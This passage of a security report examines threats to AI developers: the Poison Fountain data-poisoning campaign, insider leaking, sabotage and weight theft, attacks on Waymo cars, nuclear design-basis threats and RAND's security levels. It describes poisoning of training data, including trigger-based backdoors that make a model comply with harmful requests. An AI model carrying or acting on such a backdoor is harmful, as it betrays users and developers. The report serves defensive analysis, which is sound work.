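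The protection is unreliable, though. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) reports that imitators could bypass Glaze, and that a newer version did no better in a test on one artist's work. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LightShed, a tool that detects the changes Glaze and Nightshade make and tries to remove them. The results for Nightshade come from experiments and don't establish that it has damaged a public generator.

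#### Poison Fountain

The website of Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", according to Futurism. An anonymous member called the project a weapon. The organisers supply a stream of code with deliberate errors and ask website owners to place hidden links to it where AI companies' crawlers will find them.

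This is attempted sabotage by the distinctions used for physical attacks, although it injures nobody. The organisers' reason is close to the one in the document that police say Daniel Moreno-Gama carried, but their method is very different from the one he allegedly used.

Zhang and colleagues examined the code that Poison Fountain supplies and found that 66.5 per cent of the samples contained invented facts, broken logic or similar faults. Yet 93.6 per cent passed a public set of filters for training code, close to the 95 per cent pass rate for genuine code. The filters mostly check the form of a document, not whether it is correct.

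They also searched for output from Poison Fountain and from "tarpits", programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, contained 564 such documents from three web addresses. FineWeb, a dataset prepared for training, contained one, which came from a tarpit.

That is more than 250 documents, but the comparison with the 2025 study is misleading because every poisoned document in that study trained the model to produce gibberish after the same phrase. Poison Fountain's samples contain many different errors, so they don't reinforce a single behaviour.

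That study inspired the organisers of Poison Fountain, according to Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*. But Poison Fountain is meant to make models worse in general, which the study did not demonstrate, since its models still wrote normally without the trigger. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that the general loss of quality depends on the poisoned share of the training text, following an approximate power law. A few hundred documents among billions are a tiny share.

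There is therefore good evidence that material like the campaign's reaches public archives, but none of these studies shows an effect on a commercial model. Researchers could test for one by training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes a realistic amount of Poison Fountain's code, then comparing the programs the models write. Among these protests, only the rabies story had a documented effect on a public product, and it worked through search.

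Data poisoning is rare even on forums devoted to the dispute over AI. Zhang and colleagues collected 931,640 Reddit posts and found 3,312 actions against AI that people discussed or reported taking, of which only 4.6 per cent involved data poisoning. Within a given forum, people who posted about actions against AI were also less likely than other members to write abusive posts, so a security team that looked for saboteurs among the most abusive users would often miss them.

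### Insiders with a cause

An employee who steals for money or for a state usually wants to stay unnoticed, keep his job and get paid. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI computers while he was secretly working with technology companies in China.

An ideological insider also misuses his access, but for a cause. He may want the public to know what he did and may accept being fired or imprisoned for it. His finances may show none of the large debts or secret payments that can expose a thief. His opinions, like those of an outside attacker, are a poor guide to whether he will act. Jacob Coxon made his point by resigning from Anthropic with a public warning, without misusing any access.

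There is little evidence about such people at AI companies. Futurism, citing an anonymous source, reports that Poison Fountain's members work for major American AI companies. Even if they do, the campaign as described requires no access to an employer's systems. The OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder did have access, but published accounts don't link him to a cause.

#### Leaking, sabotage and theft of weights

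Cases from other fields, and one from the early days of open AI research, give a better idea of what an insider motivated by a cause might do.

**Leaking** is giving confidential information to outsiders. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists many secret documents because he believed the agency's surveillance was wrong. An employee who thinks an AI company is hiding a danger might do the same, and many people would regard them as a whistleblower. A leak could also help someone violent. Moreno-Gama allegedly carried a list of names and addresses, and an insider could supply a more accurate list or a plan of a data centre's power supply.

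Sabotage by an insider can be simple. In December 2020 Steven Brandenburg, a pharmacist in Wisconsin, deliberately left more than 500 doses of Covid-19 vaccine out of the refrigerator. He believed conspiracy theories about the vaccine, including that it could alter people's DNA. The hospital gave 57 people doses from the affected vials before it knew the full extent of what he had done. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to three years in prison.

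An engineer at an AI company might delete checkpoints or corrupt training data. Hu and colleagues point out that companies usually choose their post-training data privately, so an insider could reach data that outsiders can't. Souly and colleagues found that the success of a poisoning attack in post-training also depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. In that experiment, the poison made a model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. Souly and colleagues note that companies often get post-training data from outside contractors, so the saboteur could work for a contractor instead of the AI company.

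**Theft of model weights** is harder to illustrate from public cases. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on 4chan, about a week after Meta began sharing them with many approved outside researchers. The person's motive is unknown. Companies guard the weights of their most valuable models much more closely, so the leak is weak evidence of how easily an employee could copy them.

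An attacker's cause also affects whether he would want to steal a model's weights. Someone who fears that AI will kill everyone has little reason to steal them, because every copy puts the system he fears into more hands. Theft makes more sense for someone who thinks AI should belong to everybody, or for an extremist who wants to use a model without its safeguards.

### What an extremist could do today

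Planting false web pages is the easiest of these attacks. The journalist did it in 20 minutes without special skill, and members of r/poisonai fooled a public search engine. But the effect lasts only until the company notices, so this attack is better suited to spreading a lie than to stopping AI.

An extremist could also try to poison training data, since anyone can publish text, but would have no reliable way to learn whether it had worked. A backdoor planted this way harms nobody until its trigger appears, and the developer can search for the poison in the meantime. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, considers an attacker who gives an advanced AI system secret loyalties and then uses it to seize power. No experiment so far suggests that a lone extremist posting on public websites could do this.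 A state, or an insider who handles training data, would have a better chance.

For an extremist who already works at an AI company, leaking is the most plausible of the three insider acts, because many jobs provide the access it needs. Sabotage is plausible for the smaller number of employees who can change training data or delete files. Copying the weights of a leading model is the hardest, though the difficulty depends on the company's security and the attacker's skill. An extremist outside the company would first have to get hired, which could take months or years.

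Outsiders can currently judge what an ideological insider would be able to do, but not how many have tried. Developers know more, because a company can dismiss a leaker without explaining why, though its engineers may mistake a deliberate error in the training data for an accident. Even when a case becomes public, as the OpenAI one did, the motive may not emerge until a trial. Companies could fill part of the gap by sharing anonymous reports of insider incidents that record the act, the person's access and the apparent motive.

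## How has vandalism of robots and driverless cars changed their deployment?

Attacks on driverless taxis have led operators to withdraw cars from particular districts for days or weeks, but the fleets have continued to grow. The cars work on public streets, where anyone can block them, kick them or set fire to them. Most of the people who have done so were neither organised nor extremist. Some were celebrating a festival or protesting about something else, and a few were angry with the cars themselves. Nearly all well-documented cases involve Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

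### The fires in San Francisco and Los Angeles

On the night of 10 February 2024, an empty Waymo car came down a street in San Francisco's Chinatown where crowds were celebrating the Lunar New Year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxi vandalized, set ablaze in San Francisco’s Chinatown* (2024), people surrounded the car, covered it in graffiti, smashed its windows and threw a firework inside. The car caught fire, but nobody reported an injury. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Waymo continued operating in the city the next day.

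Future of Being Human's *Setting fire to self-driving cars won't help build a better future* reports that, by some accounts, the Waymo car stayed where it was because the crowd and the fireworks had confused its navigation system. If so, the car was a stationary target partly because Waymo designs its cars to be cautious around people.

The fires in Los Angeles on 8 June 2025 had a much larger effect on service. During protests against immigration raids, people burned at least five Waymo cars, and the heat set off a chain reaction in their lithium-ion batteries. According to Scientific American's *Thermal Runaway Explains Why Waymo Cars Burned So Completely* (2025), temperatures passed 1,000 degrees Celsius and the batteries gave off hydrogen fluoride, a gas that injures the lungs, so a burning car endangers the crowd around it.

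Waymo withdrew in stages:

- **9 June:** It removed its cars from downtown Los Angeles with guidance from the police, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Halts LA Service After Cars Destroyed During Protests* (2025). 404 Media (2025) reported that it also disabled the cars' ability to drive into the area. Service stopped in part of San Francisco too.
- **13 June:** It paused service throughout Los Angeles ahead of a weekend of "No Kings" protests, CBS News (2025) reported.
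- **14 June:** It extended the suspension to San Francisco, Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix for the day of the protests, according to KFI AM 640's *After Cars Torched, Waymo Robotaxis Suspended During "No Kings" Protests* (2025).

Waymo did not say when it would return to downtown Los Angeles, but California Insider reports that the company soon announced a larger Los Angeles service area that included downtown. That expansion came in June, so the suspension probably lasted no more than about three weeks.

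The financial loss was modest for a company of Waymo's size. Fortune (2025) puts the cost of each car at $150,000 to $200,000, so the five cars cost between $750,000 and $1 million. They made up about 0.4 per cent of the fleet, according to Benzinga's *Tesla Robotaxi Rival Waymo Suspends Services In Downtown LA Following Vandalism*. Waymo could replace them and continue expanding.

### Attacks in 2026 and how common they are

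On 11 July 2026 a man climbed onto a Waymo at a busy junction in East Hollywood, shattered its windscreen and pulled parts out of the roof while shouting at the sensor on top. Traffic stopped until the police arrested him. International Business Times Australia's *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo* reports no known motive.

In Denver, one man allegedly attacked Waymo cars at least 30 times between the service's launch there in September and late November. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*, he stopped his car in front of them, placed traffic cones around them and threw eggs. His Toyota belongs to a fleet that Lyft drivers can lease. Jalopnik infers in *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* that he resents the competition, which is plausible, but nobody has publicly identified him or asked him about his motive.

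Waymo puts the cost of cleaning egged cars in Denver at about $2,000 so far, or $67 per attack. Burning one car does as much financial damage as two or three thousand eggings.

#### The missing rate

Nobody appears to publish a rate of vandalism per car or per mile, but partial figures exist. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026, when Waymo's driverless cars probably covered more than 100 million miles. In the only crash that looked deliberate, an SUV cut in front of a Waymo and then backed into it twice. Crash reports of this kind leave out most vandalism, such as tyre slashing, because it injures nobody.

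Arson attacks in San Francisco and Los Angeles destroyed at least six Waymo cars, and the company's fleet has driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, according to Stumpf in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. Even at $200,000 a car, the fires cost less than half a cent per mile. But five of the cars burned on one day in one city, so the average is nearly useless for deciding where to send a car on a given night.

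The Denver figures have a similar problem, because one man allegedly carried out all 30 attacks. Waymo runs just over 100 vehicles there, so 30 attacks in under three months is about three for every ten cars or, at that pace, more than one per car in a full year. If that man stopped, the rate could fall almost to zero.

Repeat attackers have caused trouble elsewhere too, and stopping one may prevent more attacks than any change to the cars. In August 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged a 45-year-old man over four attacks on Waymos in less than six weeks. In the last, he allegedly caved in the windscreen of a car with a passenger inside. He was already on release in other cases, one of which also involved damage to a Waymo, according to SVDaily's *Man Charged With Vandalizing Waymo Vehicles* (2025).

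### How a robot learned to avoid children

Operators may be able to predict when and where trouble is likely, even if they can't tell which passer-by will turn violent. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić et al., 2015) tested this idea with a wheeled robot in a Japanese shopping centre. Children often blocked its path, and some insulted, kicked or punched it.

The researchers worked in three steps:

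1. They used their observations to build a statistical model of when abuse occurred. It took account of how long an encounter had lasted, how many people were nearby, and whether those people were taller than 1.4 metres, a rough way to distinguish adults from children.
2. They combined the model with a simulation of how pedestrians move, so that the robot could estimate the risk of abuse for the routes open to it.
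3. When the risk became too high, the robot moved towards an adult or a busier area before the abuse began.

In the real shopping centre, the robot suffered less abuse when it used this method.

An invented example shows how the robot can reduce abuse without information about any particular child. Suppose it meets 20 groups of unaccompanied children a day, and one in four abuses it. It also meets 80 groups with an adult close by, and one in 40 abuses it. That makes an average of seven abusive encounters a day. If the robot reaches an adult in time in half of the unaccompanied encounters, and those children then behave like accompanied ones, the average falls below five.

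A robot that uses this method can't serve or entertain the children it flees from. The signs of danger also depend on the setting. Adults protected the robot in the shopping centre, but the danger in Chinatown came from a crowd. An operator of driverless taxis would do better to watch for announced protests and street festivals. It would also have to act earlier, since a car can't drive away once people have boxed it in.

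#### Why the children did it

In a companion study, *Why Do Children Abuse Robots?*, researchers interviewed 23 children aged five to nine who had seriously abused the robot. Most had abused it because they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed doing so, although they saw it as human-like. About half thought it could perceive the abuse.

These answers suggest that making a robot seem more like a person may not always protect it, because a child who wants to see a reaction may find a responsive machine more fun to torment. There is still some evidence that people treat humanlike robots better. According to *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), Bartneck and Hu found in 2008 that how intelligent a robot seemed affected people's willingness to destroy it.

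### Will passers-by help?

Young adults also mistreat robots. In a field experiment described in *Too good to be true* (2024), people who did not know they were in a study met either a human or a small robot called Nao. Several of them stole from the robot or handled it aggressively, and nobody did either to the human. Far more people ignored the robot than mistreated it; 388 walked past it, compared with 17 who walked past the human.

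The robot asked its abusers to stop, with mixed results. The researchers suggest that some people may have carried on because they found its protests funny. A recorded plea from a driverless car might also encourage a drunken crowd to continue.

More encouragingly, *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025) reports that during 15.5 hours in public places, passers-by stepped in 29 times, about once every half hour, to help a robot that hesitated. But helping a robot is much safer than confronting someone who is smashing it, so the study can't show how many people would defend one. When a man attacked a Waymo in San Francisco in January 2026, some onlookers reportedly cheered him on.

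### The choices operators face

#### Withdrawing during unrest

Waymo applied the same logic as the robot in the shopping centre when it suspended service in June 2025. The organisers of the "No Kings" protests had announced a date, so the company could withdraw its cars before protesters arrived, even though it could not know who might start a fire.

Withdrawing the cars protects them and their potential passengers, but it leaves residents without a service they may rely on, perhaps when they most want to get away. Nobody can say how many fires the wider suspension prevented, if any, because no cars were on the streets to attack. If operators withdrew after every threat, hostile people could keep the cars out of a district through threats alone.

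#### Helping passengers from a distance

Doug Fulop and two other passengers were inside the car during the San Francisco attack of January 2026. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) reports that the man punched the windows for six minutes and screamed at them for "giving money to a robot". Waymo's support staff told them to stay inside. Nobody took control of the car remotely, and the passengers couldn't drive it. The car moved off only when the man became distracted and stepped far enough away. After the attack, Fulop stopped using Waymo at night.

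A human driver might have edged forward or reversed. If Waymo let its cars do the same, they could injure the attacker or someone standing behind the car. The cars would also have to distinguish attackers from the many more people who stand close to a car for innocent reasons, which is the same base-rate problem as in screening angry internet users.

*REVIVE* (2026) proposes a system to detect vandalism of driverless vehicles and help the vehicles recover. Earlier detection could bring in support staff or the police sooner, but someone would still have to decide whether the car may move while a person is in its way.

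Complaints have continued. In July 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reported another attack that had left a passenger "helpless and in grave danger". But Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology writer whose Waymo was surrounded in Los Angeles by five people on e-bikes who tried to open its doors, told The New York Times that he felt safer than in an ordinary taxi. This was partly because the car's cameras were recording everything and partly because a frightened driver might have urged him to hand over his wallet.

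#### Cameras and the police

A driverless car needs cameras to navigate, so it records people in the street whether or not anyone attacks it, and police can ask for the footage. In a hit-and-run case unrelated to vandalism, Los Angeles police obtained video from a Waymo and published it to find the driver, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*.

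Critics object that cameras meant for safety can make the cars a target. Someone protesting against immigration raids may destroy a passing Waymo because they believe the police could use its footage. Lega Nerd's *I robotaxi di Google hanno un problema di vandalismo* (2025) reports that some protesters see the cars as symbols of surveillance, and that deportations under Donald Trump have increased fears that the images will be misused.

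Waymo told eWeek that it had "no reason to believe" the protesters in Los Angeles had singled out its cars, some of which had been dropping off passengers nearby. According to Gizmodo, its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, says the company will challenge, limit or reject requests for footage that lack a valid legal basis, such as a warrant.

The first answer has some support, because people also burned other vehicles that day. The Waymos had slogans against the immigration authorities on their sides, which show what the protest was about but not why anyone chose those cars. A researcher could test the objection by comparing how often protesters attacked Waymos and ordinary cars parked on the same streets.

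Mawakana's answer is weaker because a protester who fears the police will not be reassured that they need a warrant, which they may well get. Her policy also covers only requests from the police, and Waymo sometimes contacts them itself. It reported two 15-year-olds whom it suspected of drinking in one of its cars and firing a toy gun from it. The police then joked on Facebook, "Parents, do you know where your teens are? @Waymo does!", according to FindLaw.

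Waymo has also tried to win people over, for example by having local artists decorate some of its cars. But O'Kane (2025) reports in *Waymo co-CEO on robotaxi vandalism* that Mawakana has made clear the company also wants vandals prosecuted. It needs usable recordings to do that.

Waymo's privacy rules can hinder police investigations. In one burglary case, the company had blurred the faces in its exterior footage and no longer had the interior footage when police filed a warrant months later, according to Fox News' *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta neighborhood*. Keeping clear images for longer would help detectives, but it would also strengthen the critics' objection. Even good footage may not lead to charges. In Denver, police had photographs and video of the man with the eggs and knew which car he drove, but prosecutors initially declined to charge him because the eggs had done no lasting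 damage.

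## Which attackers should a developer plan for?

A developer can't move a data centre out of danger the way Waymo can take its cars off the street before a protest, so it has to decide years ahead which attackers its walls, guards and computer networks should be able to stop. Because estimates of how often each kind of attacker will strike are too crude to settle this, planners in some fields mostly set likelihood aside. They describe an attacker with particular skills and equipment, assume he will attack, and build defences that would stop him.

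Suppose an alarm sounds when an intruder crosses a data centre's fence, and guards need five minutes to reach the computer hall. A door that can withstand a crowbar for eight minutes is good enough if the planner assumes the attacker will bring one. But if the planner assumes a power saw that cuts through the door in two minutes, the site needs a stronger door or closer guards.

The planner can make this calculation without knowing whether an attack will come once in 50 years or once in 500. Choosing which attacker to plan for still takes some judgement about likelihood, since nobody would pay to stop an attacker they considered impossible.

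### The design basis threat at nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators choose an attacker to plan for, which they call a design basis threat. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets it for civilian sites and has included it in its regulations since 1979. Operators must be able to defend against this attacker "with high assurance". The NRC draws on regular contact with intelligence agencies and police, according to *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control* from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body.

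The NRC has one design basis threat for sabotage and another for the theft of nuclear material, according to its *Threat Assessment*. The two need different defences because a thief has to get out with the material, while a saboteur only has to reach the right equipment and destroy it. Guards at the exit might therefore stop a thief but not a saboteur.

The sabotage rule, which FindLaw reproduces, describes attackers who may use force, stealth or deception, in one group or several, through one entrance or many. These attackers have military skills, are "willing to kill or be killed", and know enough about the plant to identify particular equipment. The Nuclear Energy Institute's description also includes automatic weapons, explosives, vehicle bombs and possible help from an insider. The NRC keeps secret the number of attackers it currently assumes. In the 1990s it assumed three, plus one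 insider who supplied information but took no part in the assault, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine.

Each operator then plans its own defence. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* describes three zones at each plant, with entry more tightly restricted nearer the centre.

#### Testing the defence

Since 1991 the NRC has tested these defences with "force-on-force" exercises, in which a mock attack force tries to reach its target. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC held them at each plant every eight years until the attacks of 11 September 2001, and every three years after that.

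In April 2026 the commissioners voted that the NRC should stop leading the exercises by 2028. Operators will run them while NRC staff watch, though the NRC will still choose the target inside the plant. It will also stop labelling results "effective" or "ineffective". Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that the exercises will become more realistic because operators know their plants best. He also said that both sides will learn more if neither is trying to win. But an operator that helps to plan its own test has an interest in passing, and without the labels outsiders will find it harder to tell whether it passed.

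#### What operators can leave to the state

A design basis threat also limits what an operator must defend against. The NRC's threat covers attacks by land, by water and over the internet, but not from the air, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations*. Under another American nuclear rule, operators do not have to design their plants to withstand attack by an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government. Armies and air defences have to deal with both kinds of excluded attack.

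An AI developer could draw a similar line and leave out military strikes like those on data centres in the Gulf and Russia.

#### The argument over "credible" threats

In June 2026 the NRC proposed replacing many of its detailed security rules with broader performance goals, to reduce the burden on operators while maintaining protection against "credible threats". The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates that the whole package, which also covers matters such as drug testing, would save about $45 million to $52 million a year. *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), a statement from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, objects that the proposal would let plant owners dramatically weaken their protection against terrorists, and that its purpose is simply to save them money.

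Both sides accept that plants should be able to stop credible attackers, so their disagreement is partly about how likely different attackers are. A developer that chooses which attackers to plan for will face the same temptation to dismiss those that are expensive to defend against as unrealistic.

### RAND's five attackers and five security levels

The closest equivalent for AI comes from RAND's 2024 study of how to protect model weights. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of AI companies. They then defined five classes of attacker, which they call operational capacities (OC1 to OC5):

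| Class | Roughly comparable to | Budget for one operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security skills, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or one insider | Up to $1 million | Criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
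| OC4 | 100 experts, for a year, with a state's help | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 experts, for years, with access built up over decades | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

Each class has a matching security level, which includes the measures of the levels below it. For example, a company at Security Level 3 (SL3) can probably stop OC3 attackers. Nevo and colleagues are less confident about SL5, writing only that one could "plausibly" claim it would stop most OC5 operations. In 2024, they considered SL5 impossible to achieve.

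Insiders first appear in OC3, although Nevo and colleagues call them one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2. An insider has far less money and expertise than a criminal gang but starts with access to the company's systems. OC3 includes both because stopping them requires a similar investment, though some of the measures differ.

The study also scores how likely each class is to succeed with each of its 38 methods of attack. The scores run from 1, for a chance of up to 20 per cent, to 5, for more than 80 per cent:

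| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or recruiting staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting past physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

These are RAND's rough averages of expert opinion, not measured success rates. The experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

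A score of 1 doesn't mean that a company can ignore the method, because the scores are for a single attempt. If an attacker has a 10 per cent chance and ten attackers try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = about 65 per cent

Many weak attackers can therefore be as dangerous as one strong one, provided that they do keep trying.

### Work on the scale since 2024

The original study covers only the weights. In July 2026 RAND applied the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques a company uses to build better models. The experts it consulted worried most about spies who cultivate or recruit employees, and about staff who accidentally reveal information at a conference or over a drink. A company may choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its research ideas.

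Other work concentrates on SL5, including that of a non-profit task force founded in March 2025, which brings together security staff from AI companies, data-centre firms and government. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the task force's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They want leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore starts with the work that takes longest, such as constructing suitable buildings and persuading chip makers to change their designs.

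Their main concern is a company close to automating AI research. A rival state might want to steal the company's system or stop the company from finishing it. They therefore also want to keep the models unaltered and working, two aims the 2024 study left out. They list physical intrusion as a method of attack, and their requirements for buildings depend on whether a company is guarding only against theft or also against sabotage.

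The draft sorts staff into five grades, with deeper background checks for those with the most access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also don't know whether a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service. The company may need the government's help.

Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 study, goes further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposing a national effort to reach that level. He also warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If he is right, people who now belong in OC1 may be able to do what once took a professional, and the examples in the table will go out of date.

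### Where extremists and insiders fall on the scale

RAND's scale places the attackers in this report very differently according to whether they want to steal something or to destroy it:

| Attacker | Place on RAND's scale | Harm that the scale leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lone extremist without hacking skills | OC1 at most | Killing an executive, setting fire to an office |
| Small group of saboteurs | OC1 or OC2, or higher with skilled hackers | Cutting off a data centre's electricity |
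| Well-resourced terrorist organisation | OC3 | A bombing or an armed attack on staff |
| Insider with a cause | OC3 | Deleting files, or giving home addresses to someone violent |

RAND's scale ranks attackers by their ability to steal model weights, not by the damage they could do with fire. The saboteurs who cut off power in Berlin would probably rank near the bottom. Daniel Moreno-Gama, who allegedly threw the petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home, might not even reach OC1, the lowest level, because nothing in the published case suggests that he could break into a computer network.

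The scores for break-ins can mislead in the same way. RAND counts an attempt as successful only if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. By that measure, the man who got into Anthropic's lobby failed, although he was close enough to hurt someone.

The order of the levels is a problem too. Measures to protect executives and other key staff appear only at SL5, the level meant for the most determined states. A company that worked up the levels in order would secure its weights long before it posted a guard at its chief executive's house. In practice, companies don't wait until SL5 to protect their staff. Anthropic's security team, for example, has already changed a visiting executive's route to avoid a protest.

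Nevo and colleagues state that they are dealing with theft, so none of this is a mistake on their part. Many of their measures, such as the guards that SL2 requires at data centres, would also hinder an arsonist. But a developer that uses the scale as its whole threat model has a design basis threat for theft and none for sabotage or violence. The NRC's separate design basis threats for theft and sabotage are a better example to follow, though an AI company would need to add a third for attacks on its staff.

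### What rules and company policies require

No government sets a design basis threat for AI companies the way the NRC does for nuclear plants. The main rules either let the company choose which attackers to plan for or don't mention how strong the attackers might be.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories of its safety and security chapter must set a "Security Goal" that states which attackers their defences are meant to stop. It must cover "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The first category would include extremists, though the code doesn't use the word. Signatories promise to protect physical infrastructure as well as models, but the stated purpose is to prevent theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised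 release.

California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". That wording covers everyone from a student to a foreign army, so it doesn't help a security team decide how strong an attacker to prepare for.

The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, points out that the US federal government has no general requirement for background checks on people with access to AI data centres. Systems that cloud companies run for federal agencies must meet stricter rules, but most private operators fall under a mix of state laws, industry rules and voluntary guidelines.

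Company policies are more specific about attackers. The 2025 versions differed a good deal:

- **Anthropic** published the clearest list. For the models it then considered most dangerous, it aimed to stop hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and ordinary insiders from stealing the weights. It excluded states that target the company specifically, and insiders who have access to the systems that handle the weights.
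- **Google DeepMind** used RAND's scale and recommended a higher level for more dangerous abilities. It started at SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction and went up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research.
- **OpenAI** listed types of protection, such as access controls and several layers of defence, instead of naming a class of attacker that they should defeat.

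Companies revise these policies often, so the 2025 wording is only a guide to how they approach the question. Anthropic's exclusion of insiders with access to the weights is striking, because they are the employees best placed to steal them. Anthropic was at least candid about this, so an outsider can see exactly which attackers it didn't claim to stop. SL2, as Nevo and colleagues define it, doesn't cover insiders at all. OpenAI's approach makes it hardest to judge whether the protection is adequate, because a list of security measures doesn't show which attackers they would stop.

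None of these rules or policies requires a developer to protect its staff from violence, because they are meant to limit the harm a model could do to the public. A stolen model can spread that harm, but an attack on an executive can't. Employers have other legal duties to keep their staff safe, but a security team that checks its plans only against the AI rules could meet every requirement and still have no written plan for a petrol bomb attack.

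### Who deserves priority?

Developers have limited money and attention, and people who study the problem disagree about where most of it should go.

#### Extremists, because they are already acting

A developer might start with extremists because they have recently attacked homes, offices and building sites, and could kill someone soon. The American Security Project thinks people in the United States are more likely than agents of a state to physically attack data centres there. A company can also protect itself against a lone attacker, but not against an army.

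The record so far is short, and several of the people who threatened AI staff had no ideology, so a developer that prepared only for extremists would overlook people like them. Guards and locked doors work against attackers with or without an ideology.

The case would be stronger if attacks became more frequent even after allowing for wider press coverage, if attackers began to work in groups, or if someone who understood a data centre's power and cooling planned an attack on it. Several years with nothing worse than minor property damage, such as a scorched gate, would weaken it.

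#### States, because they can do the most damage

A state can spend $1 billion on an operation that an extremist would have to attempt with $1,000. It can steal a model without anyone noticing or destroy several data centres in a week. Those who would plan for states first also point out that preparation takes years, so a company that waits for proof that a foreign agency is after its weights will not have time to redesign its buildings.

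The small number of known cases is weak evidence against this view. Many national security experts told Nevo and colleagues that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. But the same secrecy makes it hard to check whether the danger justifies the strictest security measures. Those measures slow down research, and some experts doubt that they would work.

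The strongest evidence for this position would be a confirmed attempt by a state to steal or sabotage a leading model. The value of the weights also matters. A state gains little from stealing them if rivals can build an equally good model within a few months, but a great deal if one company's model can do most of the work of AI research. A small company whose models are no better than those anyone can download should probably rank states last among the attackers it plans for.

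#### Insiders and ordinary criminals, because they are the most common

The American Security Project cites industry surveys in which breaches by insiders are five times as frequent as those by outsiders. RAND's experts also saw leaks by staff as a major risk at every level, and in a recent case an OpenAI engineer was accused of hiding a recorder. Companies have dealt with fraud, theft and angry former employees for decades, so they know a good deal about what works against insider threats.

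The surveys count breaches but don't measure the damage they do, so frequency alone isn't enough to decide which attackers to plan for. If the average breach by an outsider does more than five times as much damage as one by an insider, outsiders do more harm in total. The surveys also aren't specific to AI companies, and surveys of this kind often include careless mistakes as well as deliberate misuse.

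A developer could answer this from its own incident records if they include costs, but people outside the company have less evidence. The American Security Project notes that companies don't have to report physical intrusions at data centres and rarely do, so nobody can say with confidence how often intruders get in.

#### Setting priorities by target

The three positions conflict less when a developer considers each thing it is protecting separately. For the safety of staff, lone attackers matter most, whether or not they have a cause. For the power supply, the most likely serious attacker outside a war is a small group of saboteurs. For the model weights, it makes sense to consider insiders and states together, because recruiting an employee is one of the easiest ways for a state to gain access. RAND's experts estimated that a criminal gang or a state agency would have at least a 60 per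 cent chance of succeeding through bribery.

The order in which a developer builds its defenses can also differ from their order of importance. Nevo and colleagues generally advise companies to get one security level working well before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply. But they say companies that will need a high level within a few years should start the slowest work early. By that reasoning, a leading developer could hire guards and restrict its employees' access this month while its architects start designing a building meant to withstand a foreign intelligence service in 2029.

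## Which protective measures work, and what do they cost?

The protective measures with the best evidence are keeping copies of data in distant places and screening people at entrances, though the research on screening comes from airports. There is little or no published evidence on how well most other measures work, including guards at executives' homes and background checks on staff.

There are also almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures in general, according to a systematic review summarized by Public Safety Canada, a government department. Some measures showed no sign of reducing terrorism and may have increased it.

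### Deter, detect, delay, respond

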